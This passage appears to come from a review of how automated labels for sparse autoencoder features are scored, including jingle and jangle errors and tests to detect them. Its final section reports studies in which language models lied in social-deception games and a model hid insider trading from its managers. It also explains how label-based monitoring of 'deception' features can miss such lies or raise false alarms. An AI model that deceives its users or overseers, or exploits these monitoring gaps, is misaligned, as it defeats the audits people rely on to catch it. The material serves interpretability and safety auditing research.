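If features differ from one another with a variance of 0.03, and one feature's scores differ between repetitions with a variance of 0.01, the coefficient is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of 0.75 and above good and values below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the repetitions differ more than the features do. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

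| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly affects simulation or detection scores, which suggests that the judge responds to meaning. But no score is reliable when the passages change. Some of the effect of changing the collection may be real, since a feature can behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. This can't explain the differences between draws, because all five draws come from the same collection. Fuzzing has poor reliability in every row. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above chance, so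 there was little to measure reliably.

Detection's reliability coefficients were low there mainly because the features' scores hardly differed, not because each score varied widely. The detection test used ten activating and ten other texts, so each answer changed the score by 0.05. Across the five draws, the standard deviation of detection scores among features was only about 0.05 to 0.06, roughly the effect of one answer.

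Simulation scores varied widely between draws, and noise in individual features was not the only cause. The average over all Pythia features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. For Apertus it was 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, almost the same sequence. Independent noise would average out over a few hundred features and would not produce the same pattern in two models. Something common to all features in a draw, perhaps the ranks or order of the selected passages, must have shifted the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as mostly stable, but the average simulation scores here were not.

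In the paper's most striking example, a Pythia feature received nearly identical labels about algebraic equations in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. In four of the draws, its score was within 0.1 of the average for all features in that draw, so most of the variation seems to come from the procedure rather than the feature.

The rankings of features were also unstable, which a shift common to all features would not cause. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different runs. When only the wording of labels changed, about nine of the ten Pythia features with the best detection scores stayed the same. Between draws, fewer than one of the ten did on average, and for simulation scores the overlap was no better than chance. Ties may explain part of the detection result, because detection scores can take only a few values. Still,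 picking the "best-labelled" features from a single run for further study is largely random.

The labels, by contrast, stayed similar by automatic measures, with an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.89 between draws and 0.82 to 0.84 between collections. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot check whether scores are stable by checking whether labels are. This seems right, but the similarity figures are weak evidence that labels agree in meaning. A second Apertus feature got labels about headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly language, which have no obvious concept in common, yet their average similarity was 0.81.

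The study mainly concerns comparisons between types of autoencoder, which often rest on these scores. Together, the four choices contributed more variance than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for about half of the variance and the type for 2 per cent. Comparing four sources with one is somewhat lopsided, though, and for detection on Apertus the type of autoencoder (15 per cent) mattered more than the explainer (9 per cent) or the wording (13 per cent). The study also used only one judge and one layer of each model. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation over several draws and being cautious about scores with a coefficient below 0.5.

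### Do high scores show that a model has learned something?

A reliable score may still be invalid, meaning it may not measure what people think it measures. Many people take a high score as a sign that the feature represents something the model has learned. If they are right, scores should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model as released and on versions with random weights. One version had the weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they took the trained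 model and replaced each token's initial vector with new random noise at every occurrence. Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features per autoencoder.

For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the random versions scored further below the trained ones. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, who made the same comparison on a one-layer model in 2023, found that scores separated trained from random weights quite well.

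Random models seem to score well because some of their features respond to particular words. One feature in the untrained model was active on the word "papers", and one in a randomised model was active on "small". A model with random weights still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word, and a label that names the word will predict the feature's activity. The control removes this consistency in how the model processes a word.

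Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the models. They calculated how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ_w q_w log₂ q_w

where q_w is token w's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest passages. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had many features that were active on a wide range of tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

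The labels for random models' features therefore deserve their high scores. "The word 'papers'" is a good description of when its feature is active. But it would be a mistake to infer that a trained model's "papers" feature and a random model's play the same role because both have that label and a high score. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores cannot establish that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

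Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a fully trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In another, the encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature is active, stayed random. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each dictionary and then used each label to classify 50 activating and 50 random texts.

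The ordinary dictionary had an average accuracy of 0.90, and the one with nearly random decoder directions had 0.88. With random encoder weights, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

The "nearly random" constraint still leaves directions a lot of room to change. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder could also still learn when each feature should be active. Detection depends only on when a feature is active, so it is not surprising that scores stayed high in this baseline and fell when the encoder was random.

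Two dictionaries can have equally good labels even when one has largely learned its directions and the other's have stayed close to their random starting points, so label scores are weak evidence of how similar two decoders are. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Do better scores predict better steering?

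If a label also describes what a feature does to the model's output, dictionaries with higher-scoring labels should be better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 90 dictionaries across three models, five types of autoencoder and six levels of sparsity. They scored the labels by a judge's accuracy on a detection task.

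To measure steering, they raised one feature at a time while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept in the label, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A feature therefore can't score well by making the model repeat one word endlessly.

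Wang and colleagues then compared the dictionaries in pairs, 4,005 in all, using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs in which the dictionary with the higher label score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The correlation was 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the dictionary with the higher label score also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and disappeared or possibly reversed among those with more than 500 active features per token.

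Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed how confidently the model predicted its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, for example from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen 2.5 3B. A dictionary's label score did not predict the percentage by which its steering score improved (the correlation was −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero). This does not show that label scores and usefulness are unrelated for the best steering features, as the paper suggests, because the correlation is with the improvement rather than with the steering score after selection.

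We would expect a weak relation if many labels describe the texts on which a feature is active but reveal little about its effects. Even if a feature's "deception" label scores high, raising the feature may not make the model deceive. But the study compared averages for whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether features with better-scoring labels are also better for steering than others in the same dictionary.

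## Which tests do reveal the errors?

A test for jingle has to show whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones, and a test for jangle whether two features with different labels behave differently.

### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect labels that fit several features. It compares a feature f with k neighbours, the features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. The measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. The score is

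discrimination = (1/k) Σ_g P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)]

Here g stands for each neighbour in turn, t⁺ is a text that activates f but not g, and t⁻ is a text that activates g but not f. J(t) is the probability that f is active on text t, as estimated by a judge given only t and f's label. P is the share of text pairs for which the inequality holds.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
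2. Pick the k features with the highest Jaccard index with f.
3. For each neighbour, draw m pairs of texts, each with one t⁺ and one t⁻.
4. Give the judge f's label and each text, and record the probability it assigns.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which t⁺ got the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

McCann's estimate for running the method assumes eight neighbours with four pairs each, or 32 pairs in total. Suppose that f is active on plural nouns in mathematical text, and that its neighbours are active on plural nouns in physics papers, computer code and other writing that sometimes contains mathematics. If f's label is "plural nouns", it fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess. t⁺ then wins about 16 of the 32 pairs, for a score of 0.5. If the label is "plural nouns in mathematical text", t⁺ might win 29 pairs, for a score of 0.91. With so few pairs,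 a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the test can separate these two labels but not scores of 0.6 and 0.7.

The strict inequality counts ties as failures. A judge that outputs only yes or no would output yes for every text for "plural nouns", so all 32 pairs would tie and the label would score 0 instead of the 0.5 McCann expects. Counting each tie as half a win, as the AUC does, would fix this.

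McCann estimates that the score costs roughly 32 times as much as a detection score. That estimate looks too high, because the judge rates 64 texts for the score and EleutherAI's detection test used 70. It would be right only if the judge could complete a detection test in about two calls, with many texts in each prompt.

The choice of texts and neighbours causes more serious problems. If f and g are active on exactly the same texts, there is no t⁺ or t⁻ to draw, so the score is undefined. But this is the case in which McCann proved that detection cannot tell two features apart. The score is also undefined if one feature is active only on some of the other's texts.

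At the other extreme, the 50 "birds" features that are never active on the same texts have a Jaccard index of 0 with one another, so none would count as another's neighbour. Their neighbours might instead be features for nests or feathers, and "birds" could score well against those even though 49 other features share the label. Researchers could avoid this by always including features with the same or a similar label in the comparison. McCann acknowledges that other ways of choosing neighbours would give different scores, but conjectures that the ranking of labels would stay reasonably stable.

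McCann has not published a trial of the score. The closest experiment comes from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They took 100 random features from a dictionary for each of eight models, and had two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, label them and judge each other's labels. The detection test had two versions. In the easy one, the non-activating texts were random. In the hard one, they activated a different feature with a similar decoder direction. These are some of the average AUCs for labels by Qwen:

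| Model | Other texts are random | Other texts activate a similar feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Average of all eight | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The labels lost about 40 per cent of their advantage over guessing. Gemma's lead over GPT-2 also disappeared. Its labels were no better at excluding texts that belong to similar features, so comparing the two dictionaries by the easy test would have been misleading. When Mistral wrote the labels and Qwen judged them, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

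Results were worse for the 100 features whose removal most damages the model's predictions, which may be the ones analysts most want to understand. For GPT-2, labels written by Qwen scored 0.47 on the easy test and 0.41 on the hard one, both below chance. When the labeling and judging models swapped roles, the scores rose to 0.67 and 0.63, so much of the failure depends on which model writes the labels and which one judges them.

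In the hard test, unlike in McCann's score, the activating texts may also activate the neighbour. The experiment also didn't include labels known to be correct for comparison, so some of the drop may come from a judge that cannot apply a good label to difficult texts. Even so, the experiment shows that detection scores depend heavily on how easy the negative texts are.

### Negative texts that resemble the positives

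Researchers can also test a label on harder texts without comparing its feature to others. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose negative examples that resemble the activating sentences but do not activate the feature.

The broad label "stop" got a perfect detection score against 20 random texts, even though its feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Replacing the random texts with 20 texts such as "the bus stop" and "we stop here" lowers the label's score from 1.00 to 0.50, because the judge still accepts all the activating texts but also accepts every negative. The correct label still scores 1.00. A label that mentions only "don't" scores 0.75 in both versions, so it now scores higher than the broad label.

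Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that these negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad. They also report better labels from an explainer that refines its proposals in stages and writes them in a structured format.

Close negatives can reveal that a label is too broad, which would make a jingle fallacy more likely. But they don't show which other features the label fits, and they can miss that two features share a label. For example, a feature might be active on plural nouns in algebra. The sentences most similar to its activating texts are also about algebra. Those with plural nouns activate the feature, so they can't serve as negatives, and a judge given the label "plural nouns" will correctly reject the rest. The label passes, although it fits a feature for plural nouns in computer code equally well. Texts that activate the code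 feature would reveal the problem.

### Penalising shared labels

McCann also suggests a cheaper correction, which needs no further calls to a judge:

collision-adjusted score = detection score / number of features with the same label

Dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label gives a result that is hard to interpret. In McCann's collection, 101 features have the label "plural nouns", so one with a detection score of 0.95 would get 0.95/101, or about 0.009. A label that scores 0.95 and applies to two features gets 0.475, less than the 0.5 that a useless but unique label gets. The count also grows as researchers label more of the dictionary, and the division penalizes exact duplicates, which ought to have the same label.

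A trivial rewording avoids the penalty. If an explainer labels one feature "plural nouns" and another "nouns in the plural", both keep their full scores although neither label has become more informative. An explainer optimised for this score would therefore learn to vary its wording. Analysts would then be less likely to mistake different features for the same one (jingle), but more likely to mistake duplicates for different features (jangle). Counting labels with similar meanings as the same would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how similar the meanings must be.

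### Scoring each label on the other feature

None of these tests can reveal a jangle fallacy, because each one examines a single label. As Zhang and Wang point out, redundancy is a property of pairs of features. One way to test a pair is to score each label on both features on the same texts.

Suppose that two features are active on the same 50 Hebrew texts, of which 20 are prayers. One has the label "Hebrew text" and the other "Jewish religious writing". The test also includes 50 texts in other languages, of which 10 are about Judaism. A judge that makes no mistakes would produce these detection scores:

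| Label | Score on the first feature | Score on the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew text | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jewish religious writing | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The standard procedure would give only the 1.00 for the first feature and the 0.60 for the second. An analyst could conclude from these scores that the second label is poor, but would need the cross-scores to see that the first label fits both features. If the two features were instead active on different pronouns, each label would score well on its own feature and badly on the other.

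According to McCann's proposition, the two features are active on different texts if a label's scores on them differ by more than the judge's random error. Equal scores don't show that the features are active on the same texts, because a label such as "birds" could score equally well on two features that are never active together. Cross-scoring should therefore include texts that activate only one of the two.

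Cross-scoring also needs a check that the judge is using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a stored fuzzing run for a GPT-2 feature in which a rule can ignore the label, answer yes whenever the ninth token is marked, and be right on almost every item. On texts without this cue, the judge did use the labels: simulation scores for 49 features averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A shuffled label usually comes from an unrelated feature, whereas cross-scoring uses the label of a suspected duplicate. If that label scored close to the real one, it would suggest that the two labels describe the same activity.

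This method remains a proposal. Nobody appears to have published cross-scores for a large set of matched features.

### A map of label and feature similarity

Scoring every label on every feature would be far too expensive, since a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs. A cheaper method is to calculate two similarities for each pair, one between the labels and one between the features, and plot them against each other:

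| | Features similar | Features different |
|---|---|---|
| Labels similar | Labels and features agree | Candidate for jingle |
| Labels different | Candidate for jangle | Labels and features agree |

The template for such a test comes from psychology. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) studied 459 personality scales from a public collection. They used an embedding model to turn each of the 4,452 questionnaire items into a vector, then averaged the vectors of the items in each scale. They also made vectors for the scales' names, which let them compare any two scales by content and by name.

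To set thresholds, they assumed that the collection measures between 5 and 100 different constructs. If there were five of equal size, about a fifth of all pairs of scales would measure the same construct, so they treated the least similar 80 per cent of pairs as different. If there were 100 of equal size, only about one pair in 100 would match, so they treated the most similar 1 per cent as the same. A pair was a candidate for jingle if the scales' names were among the most similar 1 per cent and their contents among the least similar 80 per cent, and a candidate for jangle if the reverse was true.

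This produced 340 candidates for jingle and 164 for jangle. Two scales called "orderliness", for example, had a content similarity of only 0.3, because one is about tidiness and the other about liking routine. Only about 6 per cent of the jingle candidates concerned the same construct in different questionnaires, and most involved near-synonyms such as "friendliness" and "amiability". Among the jangle candidates, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale shared seven items. A "happiness" scale and a "forcefulness" scale both contained items about self-confidence and self-doubt.

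These counts depend on the thresholds, as Wulff and Mata stress, so comparing them with chance makes them easier to judge. The 459 scales form 105,111 pairs. If names were unrelated to content, about 0.8 per cent of pairs, or 840, would fall in each of the two corners. The actual names therefore produce far fewer errors than random names would, especially jangle errors.

Much of the work for a similar map of features already exists. Zhang and Wang calculated both similarities for their 95,206 pairs, and He and colleagues' count of dissimilar features with similar labels covers the jingle corner. The jangle corner still needs a count of pairs that meet an identity criterion but have dissimilar labels. A percentile threshold would work badly there because nearly all pairs of features are unrelated, so even the most similar 10 per cent would be mainly unrelated pairs.

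Features have an advantage over questionnaires because researchers can compare two features' activations on the same texts instead of relying on wording. Wulff and Mata used the wording of scales as a substitute for people's answers. For material outside the embedding model's training data, the predicted correlations between scales correlated at only about 0.63 with the real ones. *What are we really measuring?* warns that similar wording can itself make questionnaire items group together, whatever they measure. Measuring the similarity of feature labels would still depend on an embedding model.

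Each criterion for whether two features are the same needs its own map. Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and for possessives would be a candidate for jangle on a map of decoder similarity, but on a map of activation similarity they would be two different features, so their different labels would not be an error.

Comparing dictionaries requires comparing the features themselves, not just their labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used labels to compare separately trained dictionaries and found that dictionaries from nearby layers were highly similar. The conclusion may well be right, but two dictionaries could also look alike because the explainer gave both the same broad labels.

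### What psychologists already do

The embedding map is recent. According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists have standard tools for jangle, such as factor analysis and tests of whether two measures are distinct, but have given jingle less attention. Factor analysis identifies groups of measures that rise and fall together, which may share an underlying cause.

Psychologists also compare how two measures relate to outside criteria. In 2021, Lawson and Robins published a guideline for evaluating both fallacies. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends stating in advance which criteria should correlate equally with the two measures and which should not, and setting a cut-off for how similar the two overall patterns of correlations must be. For two features labelled "deception", the criteria could be human ratings of whether a text contains a lie, a joke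 or a fictional story. If both features correlate equally with lies but only one correlates with fiction, treating them as the same would be a jingle fallacy.

Hanfstingl and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, propose to detect the errors by recording the theory, methods, design and findings of many studies and comparing them. If studies with identical specifications reach different results, the shared name may cover different things, which suggests jingle. Jangle is suggested when studies with different specifications keep reaching results more similar than expected by chance. They call for research on this approach and do not present a working detector. It could be easier to apply to features, because researchers can repeat the same experiment on thousands of them, while in psychology a difference may also come from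 the participants, the statistical methods and much else.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, cite an analysis that found more than 38,000 constructs in one database of psychological tests. They argue that automation can help find overlapping constructs, but that choosing which to keep also requires considering theoretical diversity and the risk of entrenching dominant frameworks.

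### Changing features and comparing the effects

All the methods so far compare texts, activations or directions. To test whether a label describes what a feature does, we have to change the feature and observe the model's output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on labels that GPT-4 had written for single neurons of GPT-2 XL. In one test, they checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fit its label and on no others. In the other, they intervened on the neuron to check whether it affected how the model used the concept in the label. Even the labels that the original method scored highest for confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used those concepts.

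Paulo, Mallen and colleagues later turned interventions into a score. They raised a feature while the model wrote, and measured how much more probable its label became to a language model that read the result. Some features that scored badly on their activating texts scored well this way, because their labels described an effect on the output. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, adds a method for testing many features without accepting too many by luck. It compares outputs with and without each feature, and expresses the evidence as a number, e, that averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect. To accept k of n features while keeping the expected share of false discoveries below α, each accepted feature needs

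e ≥ n / (kα)

Accepting 100 of 1,000 features with α at 5 per cent would require each of those 100 to have an e of at least 200. The guarantee holds even when the features' results are related, as they often are within a dictionary.

These tests still examine one feature at a time. McCann notes that one label may correctly predict the effects of several causally related features, so a good intervention score does not rule out jingle. Researchers have to compare the effects of two features to detect it, as Zhang and Wang did for "the" and possessives.

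In a larger comparison between training runs, Delisle and Tan picked five features whose activations they could change to switch a model's answer in a grammatical agreement task. They then replaced each with the feature from another run's dictionary that had the most similar direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the edit succeeded 64.8 per cent of the time with the original features and 64.5 per cent with the replacements, whereas edits with random features never succeeded. The two sets were interchangeable for this task, so an analyst who expected different results because their labels differed would commit the jangle fallacy. However, these rates cover all five features together, so differences between individual pairs could cancel out.

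In Pythia 160M, one method of choosing features gave an average decoder similarity of 0.97 between the originals and the replacements, but the edit never worked with either set. When two features both fail to produce an effect, that does not show that they do the same thing, so this kind of comparison is informative only if at least one feature has an effect.

### Comparing features without labels

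Paulo and Belrose, as McCann notes, have introduced scores that evaluate a feature without using its label. In one, a judge reads several texts, all but one of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. If the judge succeeds, the activating texts have something recognisable in common, even if nobody has described it well. The test therefore distinguishes a badly labelled feature from one that has no clear meaning.

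Two other studies offer methods that don't use labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checks how often the feature is active on them. *CE-Bench* (2025) uses pairs of stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways. It averages each feature's activations over each story and finds the feature whose two averages differ most.

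All three methods evaluate features or dictionaries rather than pairs of features, but researchers could adapt them. For two features labelled "deception", they could take the odd text out from the other feature's examples. If the judge finds it reliably, the features respond to recognisably different things, and treating them as one because of the label would be a jingle fallacy by the activation criterion. If texts written to resemble one feature's examples activate a differently labelled feature just as often, and vice versa, the pair is a candidate for jangle. Researchers use the labels only at the end, to compare them with the result.

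| Test | Does it reveal jingle? | Does it reveal jangle? | Use on features so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination score | Yes, if the comparison includes the right neighbours | No | No trial by McCann; a related test by Delisle and Tan |
| Collision-adjusted score | Only flags labels with identical wording | No, and it rewards rewording | Proposal |
| Negative texts that resemble the positives | Shows that a label is too broad, but not which features share it | No | Tested by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi |
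| Scoring two labels on both features | Sometimes, when a shared label gets unequal scores | Yes, with texts that activate only one feature | Proposal |
| Map of label and feature similarity | Finds candidates | Finds candidates | Both similarities calculated by Zhang and Wang, but no count of the corners |
| Correlations with outside criteria | Yes | Yes | Proposal; in use in psychology |
| Comparing the effects of two features | Yes, by the causal criterion | Yes, by the causal criterion | A few features and tasks |
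| Label-free tests, adapted to pairs | Yes, once researchers add the labels | Yes, once researchers add the labels | Single features and whole dictionaries only |

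## How do label errors change what a safety audit concludes?

In a safety audit, auditors investigate whether a model behaves dangerously, for instance by lying to users or cheating on tasks. Reading the model's answers is often not enough, because a good lie looks like an honest answer, so auditors also examine the model's features. One way to find relevant features is to search their labels.

### From a search word to a verdict

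Suppose an auditor who suspects that a model lies searches for "deception" in a database such as Neuronpedia and gets a list of features. The auditor then puts the model in situations where lying would give it an advantage, and either monitors the features or steers with them. If any of the features is active during an answer, the auditor suspects a lie, and if none is, the auditor takes this as evidence of honesty. If reducing their activation makes the model tell the truth, the auditor concludes that the features help to produce its lies.

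The jingle fallacy can occur when an auditor searches for features labelled "deception". Some of the results may be active when the model reads about deception, in a spy novel or a report on a fraud trial, and others when the model itself deceives someone. An auditor who treats them as the same because they share a label will suspect a model that is honestly summarising a spy novel.

A jangle error can make an auditor's search miss a relevant feature. A feature that tracks the model's lies may be labeled "secrecy" or "reassuring speeches" because the explainer happened to receive passages of that kind. An auditor who assumes from the label that it tracks something else won't watch it, and may clear a model whose lies the feature would have revealed. Searching for synonyms helps, but only when the label uses words the auditor thinks of.

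Both errors can also make a model's lying look impossible to control through steering. Jingle can lead an auditor to lower a feature for spy novels, which will not stop a lie. With jangle, the auditor may lower one feature that contributes to the lie but overlook a near-duplicate with a different label.

### What silence is worth

The size of the mistake depends on how often the watched features are active in lying models and in honest ones. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model lies in the situations tested. Let s be the chance that a lying model activates at least one watched feature (an alarm), and h the chance that an honest model does. Bayes' rule then gives

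P(lying | silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

P(lying | alarm) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)h]

In an invented example, p is 20 per cent, s is 95 per cent and h is 5 per cent. Of 1,000 models, 200 lie, and 10 of those stay silent. The other 800 are honest, and 760 of them stay silent. Only 10 of the 770 silent models are liars, so silence lowers the probability of lying from 20 to 1.3 per cent.

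Suppose the search missed most of the features that track lying, so s is really 40 per cent. Then 120 of the 200 liars stay silent, and silence lowers the probability only to 120/880, or 13.6 per cent. An auditor who still believes s is 95 per cent will report a risk about ten times too low.

Jingle mainly damages the other verdict. Suppose that the search also returned features for stories about deception, and that these raise h to 50 per cent:

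| Labels | Lying models that raise an alarm | Honest models that raise an alarm | Probability of lying after an alarm | Probability of lying after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 95% | 5% | 82.6% | 1.3% |
| Search misses features that track lying | 40% | 5% | 66.7% | 13.6% |
| Search adds features for stories | 95% | 50% | 32.2% | 2.4% |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

In the last row, the probability that a model is lying falls below the original 20 per cent after an alarm and rises above it after silence, because the alarm now goes off more often for honest models than for lying ones. An auditor who trusts the labels would conclude the opposite in both cases.

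Watching more features reduces the risk from jangle but increases the risk from jingle, because each irrelevant feature can raise a false alarm. If each does so in 1 per cent of honest models, independently of the others, at least one of 50 irrelevant features will raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, of honest models.

Auditors can't get s or h from the usual label scores. Even a detection score of 0.95 for "deception" does not show how often the feature is active when the model lies. Auditors can measure that only on answers they already know to be lies.

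### Lies that the deception features missed

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) elicited known lies from language models with a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game of hidden loyalties. One player secretly leads the Fascists, who win if the others elect that player president. Each model received a ready-made transcript in which it was the Fascist leader and, in the sixth round, two other players asked it directly which side it was on. A rule forbids lying, but nobody can check, and a newly elected president can pardon the offence.

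All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once, as did all six models tested with snails and slugs in place of the political parties. Even a model that rarely lies could meet this standard, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and a model that lies one time in ten has a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. DeLeeuw and colleagues also told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so, as they acknowledge, the results are little evidence of whether models lie without such encouragement. This matters less for testing labels, because any known lie can be used for that.

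The study used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, to see which features were active during the lies. Four features with relevant-sounding labels were inactive in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". The same features were inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier study, in which a model acting as a stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers. Only feature 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active during the game. An auditor who searched for "deception" and took inactive features as a sign of honesty would have cleared a model that was lying.

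DeLeeuw and colleagues report no activations for honest answers in the same game, so their evidence doesn't establish that feature 5665 detects lying despite its label. The game's text is full of secret roles and hidden loyalties, so a feature that responds to secrecy as a topic could be active whatever the model says about itself. In the worked example's terms, s may be close to 100 per cent for this feature, but if h is equally high, an alarm leaves the probability of lying at 20 per cent.

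The silent features may still have accurate labels. "Misinformation in news contexts" may describe exactly the texts that activate its feature. The auditor would then be wrong to expect a feature for reading about falsehoods to be active when the model tells one. The paper also gives no activation rates, only words such as "most" and "reliably". An appendix describes two of the silent features as "consistently flagged", which may mean only that keyword searches kept finding them.

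For the steering test, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B and a feature dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire. They hand-picked more than 100 features with labels about deception, lying, scheming, identity and related subjects, and adjusted them between −1 (full suppression) and +1. The model played the leader of the slugs. None of the deception features stopped it from lying when fully suppressed. When they adjusted the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model falsely claimed to be a snail at both −1 and +1. Steering did work for simpler topics. For example, lowering a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

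An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Raising a feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" to the maximum produced guilty confessions in the style of a public apology, but a search for honesty would never turn up that label. The third exception was a feature labelled "people falling for deception or trickery", which could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers. That label describes the victims of deception rather than the deceiver.

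These failures have several possible explanations besides bad labels. If several features contribute to a lie, suppressing one leaves the rest active, as with the base64 features. The occasional success when three were suppressed at once fits this explanation, but it also fits a model that was too disrupted to lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that features for lying may be so entangled with the ability to play the game that removing them ruins the play. If so, some of the garbled answers would be cases where steering did stop the lie.

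The Llama features may also have been inactive to begin with, in which case setting them to zero would change nothing. The paper measures activations in Gemma but steers Llama, so neither test helps to interpret the other. Finally, bluffing in a game when instructed to may have little in common, inside the model, with the betrayals and frauds in the passages that explainers use to write labels.

The study therefore gives good reason to think that searching for labels can miss obvious lies, but it can't tell an auditor how often.

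DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast this with a second experiment that chose features without using labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, identified the trade without making it, or refused. The average activations of many features differed clearly between trades and refusals. They conclude that unlabelled activations can separate deceptive from compliant responses. But the features that best separated the groups in a smaller Llama model had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". The differences in activation may therefore come from how much the texts dealt with making trades. Trading illegally is also different from lying about it, so a method that detects the first may not detect the second, even if both are called deception.

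### Features that detect lies and features that change them

In *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), 18 models played a longer game of social deception, in which they lied to pursue the game's goals rather than in answer to one direct question. Two sparse autoencoder features detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less. So some features do track lies, at least in this game, and a feature that fails to control a behaviour may still be useful for detecting it. Lying may activate the feature even if the feature does not contribute to the lie.

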